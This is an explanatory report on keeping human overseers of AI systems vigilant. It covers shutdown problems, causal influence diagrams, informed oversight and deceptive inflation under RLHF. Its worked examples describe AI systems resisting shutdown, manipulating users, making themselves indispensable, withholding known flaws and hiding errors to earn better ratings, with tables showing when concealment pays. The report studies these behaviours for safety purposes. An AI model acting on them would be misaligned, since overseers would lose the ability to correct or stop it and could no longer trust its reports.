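# Keeping human overseers vigilant: incentives for an AI system to report what they need to know

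## What a vigilant overseer is and why safe shutdown depends on one

Human oversight of an AI system often relies on a person, the overseer, who watches the system at work and can instruct it to stop. The overseer may be an engineer supervising a coding agent, a plant operator, or someone talking to a chatbot. This arrangement works only if the overseer asks the system to stop when stopping is needed, and the system stops when asked. Asking at the right time depends on what the overseer knows, and a capable system supplies much of that knowledge itself, through the plans it submits and its account of what it has done. A system can therefore avoid being stopped without ever disobeying an instruction, if the overseer sees no reason to stop it.

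In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) named the overseer's side of this arrangement "vigilance" and defined it mathematically. They proved that vigilance protects the human when the system meets two further conditions. Their work builds on corrigibility, an older and looser idea.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible AI system as one that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". It lists four minimum requirements. The system must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them do so. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage. And it must preserve their ability to correct it over time, so that any new system it builds is corrigible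 too.

Consider an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. For almost any such function, the agent scores higher by running than by shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. If the programmers made a mistake in writing the function, the agent also has a reason to keep them from correcting it, since the correction would lower its expected score under the existing function. Soares and colleagues point out that a shutdown button is enough for simple programs. The difficulty arises when the agent can disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build helpers that have no button.

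They studied shutdown as a small version of the whole problem. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function if the button isn't pressed and another, which rewards shutting down, if it is. If the shutdown reward is too low, the agent will accept a loss elsewhere to make a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers. A reward that is too high gives it the same kind of incentive to cause a press, possibly by doing something harmful to frighten the programmers. The researchers could not show that any utility function they examined met all of their requirements.

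The four-part list covers little of what the system should tell its programmers. It rules out deception and includes notice of broken safety equipment, but it contains no general duty to inform them of things like a flaw in a plan they are about to approve. The words "at least" before the list leave room for such a duty.

### What a system can gain by influencing a request

Causal influence diagrams are a tool for describing precisely what an agent "has a reason" to do. They are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some nodes are decisions the agent makes, some are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to make large), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to read directly from such a graph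 what the agent may have an incentive to observe or control.

Suppose a system writes a report on its own plan. The overseer reads the report and decides whether to request a stop. The system earns a reward that depends on whether the plan runs and how it turns out. A copy of the report also goes to an archive, which plays no part in the reward. The diagram then has these arrows:

- flaw in the plan → report → stop request → reward
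- flaw in the plan → reward
- report → archive

The report is the decision and the reward is the utility. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can gain reward by influencing that variable. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a simple graphical test, which requires the variable to be on, or at the end of, a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. The stop request meets this condition because the report affects the request and the request affects the reward. The flaw does not meet it, because although the system would get more reward without the flaw, writing a report does not change the flaw. The archive does not meet it either, because the report changes the archive but the archive does not affect the reward.

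The same post makes "gain by influencing" precise with a thought experiment in which the decision is split into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the stop request, and the other affects it in every other way. If the choice made in the first copy changes the reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive over the request. In the example, that choice can easily change the reward, because a wording that keeps the overseer from asking for a stop lets the plan continue earning it.

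These diagrams have limits as a safety check. Carey (2024), in his doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that a graph can rule out an incentive but can never establish that one is present, and that it doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The graph also has to be correct. *Agent Incentives* (2021) illustrates how omitting a single arrow that exists in reality, from some variable to the utility, can hide a real incentive. Carey also describes a standard learning algorithm that can be drawn in two ways. If the whole learner is the agent and the real reward is its utility, the diagram shows an incentive to shape the future state of the environment. If the agent is only the part of the learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the diagram shows no such incentive, even though the physical system is the same.

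### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt used causal influence diagrams to define a whole class of situations, which they call shutdown problems. Every one of them contains this causal chain, possibly with other variables in between:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the system's first decision, which covers everything it does before the overseer makes a request: its plan, what it tells the overseer or leaves out, and any helper systems it launches. H is the human's request, and H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the system's second decision, its response to the request. S records whether the system has actually shut down, and S = 0 means it has. U is the human's utility, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

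Keeping D₂ separate from S lets the model cover two cases. A system can choose to comply and still fail to shut down because helpers it launched at D₁ keep running, and S equals 0 only if those have stopped too. A human can also unplug the system, which makes S = 0 whatever the system chose. Carey and Everitt also don't assume that the human is rational. H is an ordinary variable that can depend in any way on what that particular human sees. The model includes only one request, but it can be applied at each moment of a longer job, with the current decision as D₂ and all the earlier ones as D₁.

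If the system's reward depends on whether it keeps running, then H lies on a path from D₁ to that reward, and the graph allows an instrumental control incentive over the request. The system could then gain by influencing what the overseer requests, before it has to decide whether to obey.

In a simple example, a system has drawn up a plan. Running the plan is worth +1 to the human if it is sound and −4 if it is flawed, while shutting the system down is worth 0. In case A, 90% of plans are sound, so running one without knowing whether it is sound has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. In case B, only half are sound, and the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. The break-even point is an 80% chance that the plan is sound, and running it is better than shutdown on average only above that point.

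### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Write x for everything the overseer observes before deciding on a request, and U₀ for the utility the human would get if the system shut down. E stands for an expected value and P for a probability. Carey and Everitt's three conditions are then:

- The system is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Whenever a shutdown request arrives, the system shuts down.
- The overseer is vigilant if E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies H = 0. Whenever the overseer's observations make the expected outcome worse than shutdown, the overseer requests shutdown.
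- The system is cautious if E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting it down leaves the human, on average, no worse off than the neutral level.

A system that is obedient and cautious, and that ensures with probability 1 that its overseer is vigilant, counts as shutdown instructable.

The "do" in the first condition comes from the mathematics of causation. It means that someone sets the request to "shut down" from outside, whether or not the overseer would have made it in that situation. Obedience in this sense also covers requests the overseer never makes. A system that obeys every request its overseer makes, but would ignore one in some situation where the overseer never asks, is only weakly shutdown instructable, even if it meets the other two conditions.

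The definition of vigilance differs from the everyday meaning in several ways. Both expected values use the true probabilities, given the system's actual behaviour and the overseer's actual observations, rather than the overseer's beliefs. Suppose that in case B the system reports every plan as sound, and the overseer trusts it. Since the report is the same for good and bad plans, it carries no information, and the expected value of running the plan is still −1.5. An overseer who lets the plan run is not vigilant, however sincere and attentive, and a system that persuaded the overseer to do so has failed to ensure vigilance. The definition therefore covers deception without referring to the system's intentions.

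The definition is lenient in other respects. An overseer can request shutdown far more often than necessary, or even every time, and still be vigilant. Vigilance also depends only on what the overseer could observe. In case A, an overseer who knows only the 90% figure can let every plan run and still be vigilant, even for the one plan in ten that does damage. The definition therefore leaves open how much the overseer ought to know. And x includes only what reaches the overseer before the request. An overseer who learns of a flaw after the plan has finished has already lost the 4 and can't recover it by requesting shutdown.

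Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean the capacity to stay alert to rare signals over a long time. This report calls that capacity "sustained attention" to distinguish it from Carey and Everitt's term. An overseer can have either one without the other. An overseer who presses stop at nine o'clock and goes home is vigilant in the formal sense. An overseer who watches a screen attentively for eight hours, but then lets a plan run when the figures on the screen imply an expected loss, is not vigilant in that sense. A lapse of sustained attention can still cause a lapse of formal vigilance if the overseer misses a warning on the screen.

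A system can be held responsible for its overseer's conduct because D₁ comes before H, so the system's earlier choices help determine what the overseer sees and how they react. Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of a system and a particular human. The same system might ensure vigilance in an expert but not in a novice. They also stress that their conditions concern behaviour and its consequences, whereas the 2015 account of corrigibility is partly about what the system attempts to do. One can in principle test behaviour without access to the system's internals and without assuming that it maximises anything.

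### What goes wrong when one condition fails

Case B shows why each condition is needed. When all three hold, an overseer who knows only that half the plans are flawed requests shutdown, the system stops, and the human ends up at 0.

In the first case, the system is not obedient. The overseer correctly asks it to stop, but it runs the plan anyway, so the expected value is −1.5 and the overseer's knowledge doesn't help.

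If the system is obedient but the overseer is not vigilant, the expected value for the human is again −1.5. The system would stop at once if asked, but the overseer approves everything, so the off switch does no more good than a broken one.

In the third failure, the system is obedient and the overseer vigilant, but during D₁ the system has ensured that shutting it down would leave the human with −10, perhaps by taking over a service that people can no longer do without. The overseer compares −1.5 with −10 and correctly lets the system run. The system has disobeyed no request, but the human still loses 1.5 on average. Carey and Everitt added caution to prevent a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

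### The proof that the three conditions protect the human

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least 0. They prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial (Proposition 6).

Everything the overseer might observe falls into two groups. The first contains each observation x at which the expected outcome is worse than shutdown, that is, E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x]. The second contains all the others.

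If x is in the first group, vigilance guarantees that the overseer requests shutdown, and obedience guarantees that the system then shuts down, so the human gets the shutdown outcome, U₀. If x is in the second group, the human does at least as well as under shutdown, by the definition of that group. Averaging over all observations, weighted by their probabilities, therefore gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. The weights are the same on both sides because the overseer's observations come before the system's second decision, so a later shutdown cannot change how likely they were. Caution guarantees that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

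Read strictly, the argument shows that the first group is empty under the three conditions. E[U | x] already counts the overseer's request and the system's response to it, so if the system stops at x, the outcome at x is the shutdown outcome and cannot be worse than shutdown. With an obedient system, then, the overseer can violate vigilance only by letting the system run when shutting it down would be better.

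A variant of case B illustrates the proof with numbers. Suppose the overseer sees the result of a test that half the plans pass. Of the plans that pass, 90% are sound, compared with only 10% of those that fail. Running a plan that passed is worth 0.5 on average, and running one that failed is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A vigilant overseer stops every plan that fails the test, an obedient system complies, and the human averages 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.

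Proposition 6 guarantees only that a system meeting the three conditions does no net harm in expectation. A flawed plan can still get through and leave the human worse off by 4. Caution is also an average, so shutdown might be very harmful on rare occasions as long as the typical case makes up for it. A cautious system that always shuts down, and so never does any work, also satisfies the proposition. Whether the system does any good depends on how well the overseer can tell good plans from bad.

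### Systems that stop themselves

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which Carey and Everitt concede is a practical drawback. The alternative is to build a system that works out for itself when to stop. They call a policy shutdown aligned if the system shuts down whenever E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], whether or not the overseer has requested it. As with vigilance, a policy can still meet the definition if it stops more often than necessary.

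A shutdown aligned system that is also cautious is beneficial, by much the same proof as before (their Proposition 8). In case B, a system that reliably recognised and dropped its own flawed plans would give the human an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 with nobody watching, compared with 0 under a vigilant but poorly informed overseer. If only expected utility under the human's present wishes mattered, the overseer might well be unnecessary.

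Carey and Everitt's main example shows what this would give up. A chatbot talks to a user, who is equally likely to value the conversation or to want it to end. Continuing is worth +1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who does not, and shutdown is worth 0. Left alone, users ask for what they want. The chatbot can, however, manipulate them in a way that reverses their requests, so that those who want to leave ask to go on and the others ask for a stop. It can then obey the request or do the opposite. From the equations that Carey and Everitt give for this example, one can work out how users fare:

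| What the chatbot does | User who wants to stop | User who wants to go on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, obeys | Asks for a stop, chat ends: 0 | Asks to go on, chat continues: +1 | +0.5 |
| Manipulates, obeys | Asks to go on, chat continues: −1 | Asks for a stop, chat ends: 0 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | Asks to go on, chat ends: 0 | Asks for a stop, chat continues: +1 | +0.5 |

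The familiar danger is a chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys them. This destroys vigilance, because users who would be better off leaving ask to stay. A stranger case is a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. It scores as well as the honest chatbot and is shutdown aligned, since it always stops when it should. Even its users count as vigilant, because they are never worse off than under shutdown, so the definition never requires them to ask it to stop. But the chatbot is not obedient, and although it ends up doing what each user wants, their actual instructions have become worthless.

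To explain what is wrong with that, Carey and Everitt use Alexander Turner's idea of non-obstruction, which concerns changes in the human's wishes and, along with them, the human's requests. A system is non-obstructive with respect to a set of such changes if, after each of them, the human still does at least as well with the system as under shutdown (E[U] ≥ E[U₀]). This would be an unreasonable demand for some changes, such as one after which the human stops paying attention. So Carey and Everitt consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human is still vigilant wherever they were before.

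Their Theorem 14 states that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of this kind. The forward direction has a short proof. The change preserves vigilance by assumption. It also preserves obedience, because obedience concerns what happens when someone sets the request to "shut down" from outside, which does not depend on the human's wishes or habits. The first part of the proof of Proposition 6 then applies to the changed human and gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

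For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a human whom the system would fail. Suppose the overseer sometimes lets the system run when the observations call for a stop. They keep the old utility function but add a large penalty whenever the system keeps running in such a situation. The value of shutdown stays the same, and a large enough penalty can push the expected value of running the system as low as one likes. If the lapse happens once in a hundred runs, a penalty of 1,000 lowers that expected value by 10, which outweighs everything in cases A and B. The construction for disobedience is similar, except that the new human also requests shutdown in exactly the situation where the system would ignore the request, even if the old human never did.

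This is why the definitions require probability 1. Under any weaker requirement, some possible set of human wishes would make a rare error disastrous. One may reasonably object that nobody holds most of those wishes. A lapse violates the theorem's condition even if it does a real overseer almost no harm. But the theorem is about retaining control whatever one turns out to want, and for that purpose the requirement seems to me no stricter than necessary.

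The chatbot that manipulates and inverts fails this test. Suppose its users stop caring about the conversation and only want the chatbot to obey them, so that obedience is worth +1 and disobedience −1. Half of their requests are still to stop and half to continue. The chatbot always does the opposite, so it averages −1. If it had shut down regardless, it would have obeyed half the requests and averaged 0. The chatbot therefore does worse than shutdown under a change that preserves vigilance. Carey and Everitt state the result as Proposition 15, that shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction.

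The same thing can happen without trickery. Suppose the system in case B, which drops its own flawed plans, ignores requests. The overseer changes their mind about the whole project, so that running even a sound plan is now worth −1, and asks the system to stop every time. The system still runs the half of its plans that are sound, so the human's average payoff is −0.5, compared with 0 under an obedient system.

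Every shutdown instructable system is also shutdown aligned. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 gives conditions under which a shutdown aligned system must also be at least weakly shutdown instructable. The system must be cautious, must not simply shut down every time, and must be able to bring about its own shutdown reliably. It must also never be able to rule out that shutdown is the better option when its overseer has asked for it or has failed to be vigilant. Such a system cannot tell for itself whether to stop, so it has to make sure that the human can tell, and then do as the human asks. The theorem does not cover the inverting chatbot, which can still work out exactly what the user wants from a reversed request.

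Safe shutdown is therefore hard to achieve without a vigilant overseer when the system is unsure of the overseer's wishes or the overseer may revise them. Carey and Everitt expect that existing methods will sometimes fail to ensure vigilance with probability 1, and they leave to later work how close a method must come to be safe in practice.

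## How much the overseer must know

An overseer who knows nothing can still meet the definition of vigilance by always requesting shutdown. Carey and Everitt say that more information, particularly about what the system will do next, helps the overseer stay vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

In case B, where half the plans are flawed, information reduces the number of plans the overseer has to stop. An overseer who can't tell the plans apart has to stop all of them, while one who learns which are flawed has to stop only half. In case A, where 90% of plans are sound, information has the opposite effect. An uninformed overseer doesn't have to stop any plans, but one who can see which are flawed has to stop one in ten to be vigilant, so more information can mean more requests.

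### A silent system that meets the definition

Applying Carey and Everitt's definition to case A gives a figure they don't calculate, which is how much the human loses when the system stays silent. If the system knows whether each plan is flawed but says nothing, the overseer lets every plan run and the human averages 0.5. If the system reported each flaw and the overseer stopped those plans, the human would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, or 0.4 more per plan.

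The silent system still meets all three conditions. It would stop if asked, stopping it leaves the human at 0, and the overseer is vigilant. It counts as shutdown aligned even while running plans it knows to be harmful, because the definition of shutdown alignment also compares outcomes given what the overseer has observed.

Carey and Everitt remark that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. Case A shows that this claim is too strong for withholding, since a tenth of the silent system's plans run only because the overseer hasn't heard about the flaw. The definition rules out only the system continuing to run when the evidence that reaches the overseer makes running worse than shutdown on average. With these payoffs, at most 20% of the plans that the overseer lets through without a warning may be flawed. The system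 can stay within that limit in case A without disclosing any flaws, but in case B it would have to disclose at least three quarters of them.

The definition can also fail a system that reports flaws. Suppose the system in case A reports every flaw, but the overseer overlooks one warning in a hundred. The human averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.896, which is nearly the best possible. But each overlooked warning is a lapse of vigilance, because the overseer could have seen it, so the system doesn't meet the requirement that the overseer be vigilant with probability 1. The silent system meets it, even though the human averages only 0.5, so a designer who aimed only at vigilance would have a reason to prefer the silent system.

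The same calculation works for any share of sound plans:

| Share of plans that are sound | Best request without a report | Average without a report | Average with full information | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (case B) | Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | Either | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% (case A) | Continue | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 99% | Continue | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The overseer loses the most from a system's silence at the break-even point, where the overseer is least sure what to do. The table also shows when vigilance gives a system a reason to report. Below 80%, a vigilant overseer stops every plan from a silent system, so a system that gains by running has to report something. Above 80%, a system can stay silent and still run every time, so a system whose plans are usually good can most easily hide the bad ones.

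### The fully informed request

A stronger condition has to depend on what the system knows. Let k be everything the system knows when the overseer decides, and let U₁ be the utility the human would get if the overseer let the system continue. The fully informed request is to stop if E[U₁ | x, k] < E[U₀ | x, k], and to let the system continue otherwise. The stronger condition is that the overseer requests shutdown whenever the fully informed request is to stop.

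An overseer who meets this condition is also vigilant when the system is obedient. If continuing is at least as good as stopping for every k that fits what the overseer sees, it is also at least as good on average. Case A shows that the reverse doesn't hold. The two conditions coincide when the overseer knows everything the system knows, because k then adds nothing to x. Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier theoretical work on the shutdown problem assumed the overseer had this knowledge.

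An overseer who always requests shutdown still passes the stronger test. To get any use out of the system, the overseer must request shutdown exactly when they would if fully informed. Meeting this condition yields 0.9 in case A and 0.5 in case B.

The fully informed request depends on what the system knows, which may not be the whole truth. Suppose the system in case A can't recognise flaws directly but runs a check that flags 80% of flawed plans and, by mistake, 5% of sound ones. A flagged plan has only a 36% chance of being sound, so the fully informed request is to stop it. An overseer who sees the result of the check stops 12.5% of all plans, more than a third of them needlessly, and lets through the 20% of flawed plans that the check misses. The human averages 0.775, which is 0.275 more than under silence, and no report from this system could raise that average further.

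Carey writes in his thesis that we need a theory of how to give a system an incentive to supply all the information its overseer needs to maintain vigilance. Taken literally, this goal is too weak, because the overseer in case A needs no information to maintain vigilance. A more useful goal is for the system to supply the information the overseer needs to make the fully informed request.

### Which facts a report must contain

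A system may know thousands of things about its plan, most of which would make no difference to the overseer. Decision theory can sort them by their value of information, which is the best expected utility a decision-maker can reach with a fact minus the best they can reach without it. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) also calls this the "value of clairvoyance". An observation is material if its value of information is positive. For a fact that the decision-maker doesn't yet observe, *Agent Incentives* adds an arrow from the fact to the decision and asks whether the fact is material in the new diagram.

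To apply this to reports, we must treat the overseer as the decision-maker. Carey and Everitt drew the request H as an ordinary variable because they were studying the system's choices. Here H is the decision and U is the quantity the overseer wants to maximize. There are only two possible requests, so a fact is material only if learning it could change which one is better. Otherwise, the overseer makes the same request with or without the fact and gets the same average result.

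In case A, whether a plan is flawed is material, and knowing it is worth 0.4. Suppose the system also knows that a plan will finish early, which adds 0.3 to its value. The overseer might like to hear this, but it is immaterial because sound plans are still worth running and flawed ones are still worth stopping. Bad news is also immaterial if the plan is still worth running. If the plan belongs to a type that fails 15% of the time, running it is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−4) = 0.25. If the type fails 25% of the time, running the plan is worth −0.25, so that fact changes the request and is material.

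However, a system can't always judge facts one at a time. Suppose a plan fails exactly when two software components have different versions. Each component is equally likely to be old or new, and the two match 90% of the time. Learning the version of one component leaves the chance of failure at 10%, so neither fact has any value alone. Together they show whether the plan will fail, and are worth 0.4. A system that omitted every fact that is immaterial alone would omit both.

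Facts can also make each other redundant. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* describes a decision-maker who observes five variables before a decision but needs only one, because the other four add nothing once that one is known. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) notes that removing one useless observation can expose another as useless, so the test has to be repeated until there are no more to remove.

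A causal diagram can show, without any numbers, that some facts are redundant. Under the rule in *Agent Incentives*, an observation can't help if the decision-maker's other observations block every path between it and the utility. Suppose a flaw in a plan affects both a test result and the plan's outcome, and the test result has no other connection to the outcome. An overseer who knows for certain that the plan is flawed gains nothing from the test result, but one who has seen only the test result could still gain from knowing about the flaw. *Agent Incentives* proves that, for a single decision, this rule finds every fact that the diagram alone can show to be useless.

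A report is sufficient if the best request given the report is always the best request given everything the system knows. This condition applies to the report as a whole, and several different selections of facts may satisfy it.

### Christiano's informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, arrived at a similar requirement while thinking about how to train AI systems. An overseer who scores an agent's actions during training can reward a bad action if the agent knows something about it that the overseer doesn't. Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the task of finding out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. In one of his examples, an agent produces a painting, and the overseer may be unable to tell by looking at it whether it is original or copies an obscure work.

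*Informed oversight*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a more abstract example. An agent hands over a string of characters, which it may have drawn at random or computed by applying a function to an input of a special form. The agent knows which it did, but the overseer can't tell from the string. The entry also discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes. The overseer could then use all of the agent's information, and the agent would have no basis for predicting that the overseer's estimate was too high or too low. But the overseer would have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built, and according to the entry, a solution that depends less on such details would be better.

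An overseer needs to know more to score actions for training than to make the same shutdown request a fully informed overseer would make. The score has to reflect how good an action is, while the request only has to reflect whether continuing is better than stopping. If one plan is worth 1, another is worth 0.2, and stopping is worth 0, an overseer with a stop button can let either plan run without knowing which is better, but an overseer who is training the system needs to know. Reports that are good enough for safe shutdown may therefore not be detailed enough for training.

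Informed oversight requires understanding only the facts the agent knows that bear on its action, not everything about how the agent works. Even those facts may be too hard for people to understand. Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand, like an overseer who stays vigilant by always pressing stop, and give up whatever those designs would have achieved.

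*Towards formalizing universality*, a post from the same line of work, asks whether large enough teams of humans could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. It defines ascription universality, a property meant to capture what it would mean for a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation. An overseer using such a system would know at least as much as the agent being supervised.

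*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras will show if an AI carries out a plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is happening. The model has information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show. If only one plan in ten tampers with the cameras and the payoffs are those of case A, an overseer who approves every plan with good footage is formally vigilant despite lacking a material fact.

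Both approaches assume that what the system knows is well defined. That is true in a causal influence diagram, but Carey notes that a real system's knowledge is often spread over thousands or millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is hard for designers to access. He also distinguishes whether a system would benefit from sharing its reasons from whether it can. A system might have every incentive to explain itself and still be unable to put what it knows into words.

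### Facts that matter to one overseer and not another

Overseers know things the system doesn't, most obviously what they want, so they need more than a one-word report of "stop" or "continue". One word would be enough if the system knew everything relevant to the choice.

Suppose a plan is worth 1 and also deletes some old backups. Four in five overseers have no use for the backups, but one in five needs them and would lose 4, leaving a total of −3. The system can't tell which kind of overseer it has. Its best recommendation is "continue", which gives an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2. If the system mentions the deletion instead, the overseers who need the backups stop the plan and the average rises to 0.8.

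A system that selects facts using its single best guess about the overseer's wishes will sometimes omit the fact that would have made them object. It would do better to report any fact that could change the request under any wishes the overseer might reasonably have. This makes reports longer, and the system still needs some idea of which wishes are reasonable. If it knew the overseer's utility function exactly, it could choose the facts perfectly, but it would then need little oversight.

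### Reporting what the system will do next

The expected values in the definition of vigilance depend on the system's future behaviour as well as its plan. In case B, suppose one system abandons a flawed plan at the first sign of trouble and loses only 0.25, while another continues and loses 4. Running the first system's plan is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 on average, compared with −1.5 for the second. A report that gave only the odds of a flaw would omit how the system would respond to one, which determines whether the overseer should approve the request.

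The overseer can't observe this behaviour in advance, because some of it depends on the request itself. *Agent Incentives* restricts value of information to facts that the decision doesn't influence, since an arrow from a later event back into the decision would create a loop in the diagram. The system can report its policy beforehand, which is the rule for what it would do in each situation, but that report is also a prediction of its own behaviour and may be wrong.

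The policy includes the system's habits of reporting, because the overseer can't interpret the absence of a warning without knowing when the system would give one. If the overseer in case B sees no warning, the chance of a flaw is zero when the system always warns of flaws, but 50% when it never does. An overseer who mistakes a system that never warns for one that always does will let every plan run at an expected loss of 1.5.

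### Supervision over time

Carey and Everitt extend their single-request model to longer jobs by treating each step as a separate shutdown problem. This works as a definition, but the right request at one step then depends on what the overseer will be able to see and do later.

Suppose in case B the flaw becomes visible halfway through, when the loss is only 0.2. If the overseer will see the flaw and stop the plan then, starting the plan is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If nobody will be watching, or the system won't mention the flaw when it appears, starting is worth −1.5. A report at the first step must therefore cover what the overseer will be able to see later and how long they will have to act on it.

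*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* gives a complete test for materiality over several decisions, but only for "soluble" diagrams, in which the decision-maker remembers the important past observations. Real overseers forget things or hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift, so they may not meet this condition. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study diagrams without this kind of memory. They prove that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but whether the others are necessary is still open.

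One obstacle is that earlier decisions can give later overseers information. Suppose a morning overseer stops every plan with a known flaw. An afternoon overseer who knows this and finds a plan still running can infer that it had no known flaw, so repeating the morning's report would add nothing. If the morning overseer was careless, the afternoon overseer needs the report repeated, even though the arrows in the diagram are the same in both cases.

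## Why rewards for results and approval teach a system to leave things out

A warning that helps the overseer can cost the system that gives it. If the warning leads the overseer to stop a plan, and the system earns its reward by finishing plans, training rewards the system for leaving the warning out. The effect follows this path:

report → overseer's belief → stop request or rating → reward

The system can therefore have an instrumental control incentive over the overseer's belief as well as over the stop request. Even a system that doesn't understand the overseer can learn to leave out bad news, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, including omissions that began by accident.

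In another post on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw this path for human feedback in general. People have to see a system's behaviour before they can rate it, so the behaviour can influence the rating. For example, a person may give a good rating to a summary that sounds credible but misses key points. A second AI system that points out such mistakes makes the person harder to mislead. But the first system can still influence the rating through the person's judgement, and it can now also gain by misleading the second system.

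### When telling pays and when hiding pays

The graph doesn't show which belief earns the most reward. Suppose a system earns 1 when its plan runs and 0 when the overseer stops it. With the plans from cases A and B, its average reward depends on what it reports:

| What the system reports | Case A (90% sound) | Case B (50% sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| The truth about each plan | 0.9 | 0.5 |
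| "Sound" every time, and the overseer believes it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In case B, the system earns more by telling the truth than by staying silent, and more still by calling every plan sound, as long as the overseer believes it. In case A, the system loses a tenth of its reward by telling the truth. Under this kind of reward, the system gains by giving good news when the overseer would otherwise stop the plan, and by keeping quiet about bad news when the overseer would otherwise let it run.

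Ratings create a similar problem. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 70% of the time and can hide its errors without penalty. The overseer sees only a log, and rates the work 1 if the log is clean and 0 if it shows an error. A system that shows its errors gets an average rating of 0.7. One that hides them gets 1.0, although it succeeds no more often. Hiding errors also removes the reward for better work. If the success rate rose to 80%, the average rating would rise to 0.8 for a system that shows its errors but stay at 1.0 for one that hides them.

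A more sceptical overseer might rate every clean log at 0.5. Hiding errors would then earn 0.5, still more than the average of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for showing them. The overseer could give some credit for an admitted failure, but the system would still do better by hiding the failure as long as a clean log earns more. If both earn the same, the system gains nothing by succeeding.

The overseer can avoid this dilemma by checking some of the results. Suppose they check 60% of clean logs, rate any hidden failure they find at 0, and rate an admitted failure at 0.5. Hiding a failure then earns an average rating of 0.4, admitting it earns 0.5, and succeeding still earns 1.

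### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple form of RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system is trained to score well on that model. Lang and colleagues studied what happens when the people see only part of what the system did.

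Let G be the true value of one run of the system, and G_obs the value the overseer expects given what they saw. J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over the runs a policy produces. If the same course of events always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs, which is the one that looks best to the overseer on average.

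The overestimation error for a run is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that both the average overestimation error and J_obs are higher. The overseer overrates the system more, and the system scores better as a result.
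- Overjustification means that both the average underestimation error and J are lower. The overseer underrates the system less, but the human ends up worse off.

In the 70% example, the average overestimation error is 0 for the system that shows its errors and 0.3 for the one that hides them. Hiding errors also raises J_obs from 0.7 to 1.0, so it is deceptive inflation.

To illustrate overjustification, suppose a system always succeeds, which is worth 1, but the overseer values a short, clean log at only 0.5. The system can instead write a long log that proves its success, but reading it subtracts 0.2 from the value to the overseer. The overseer rates the long log at 0.8, so training favours it over the short one, even though the overseer now gets 0.8 instead of 1. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with an adviser on last week's work, leaving no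 time to discuss what to do next.

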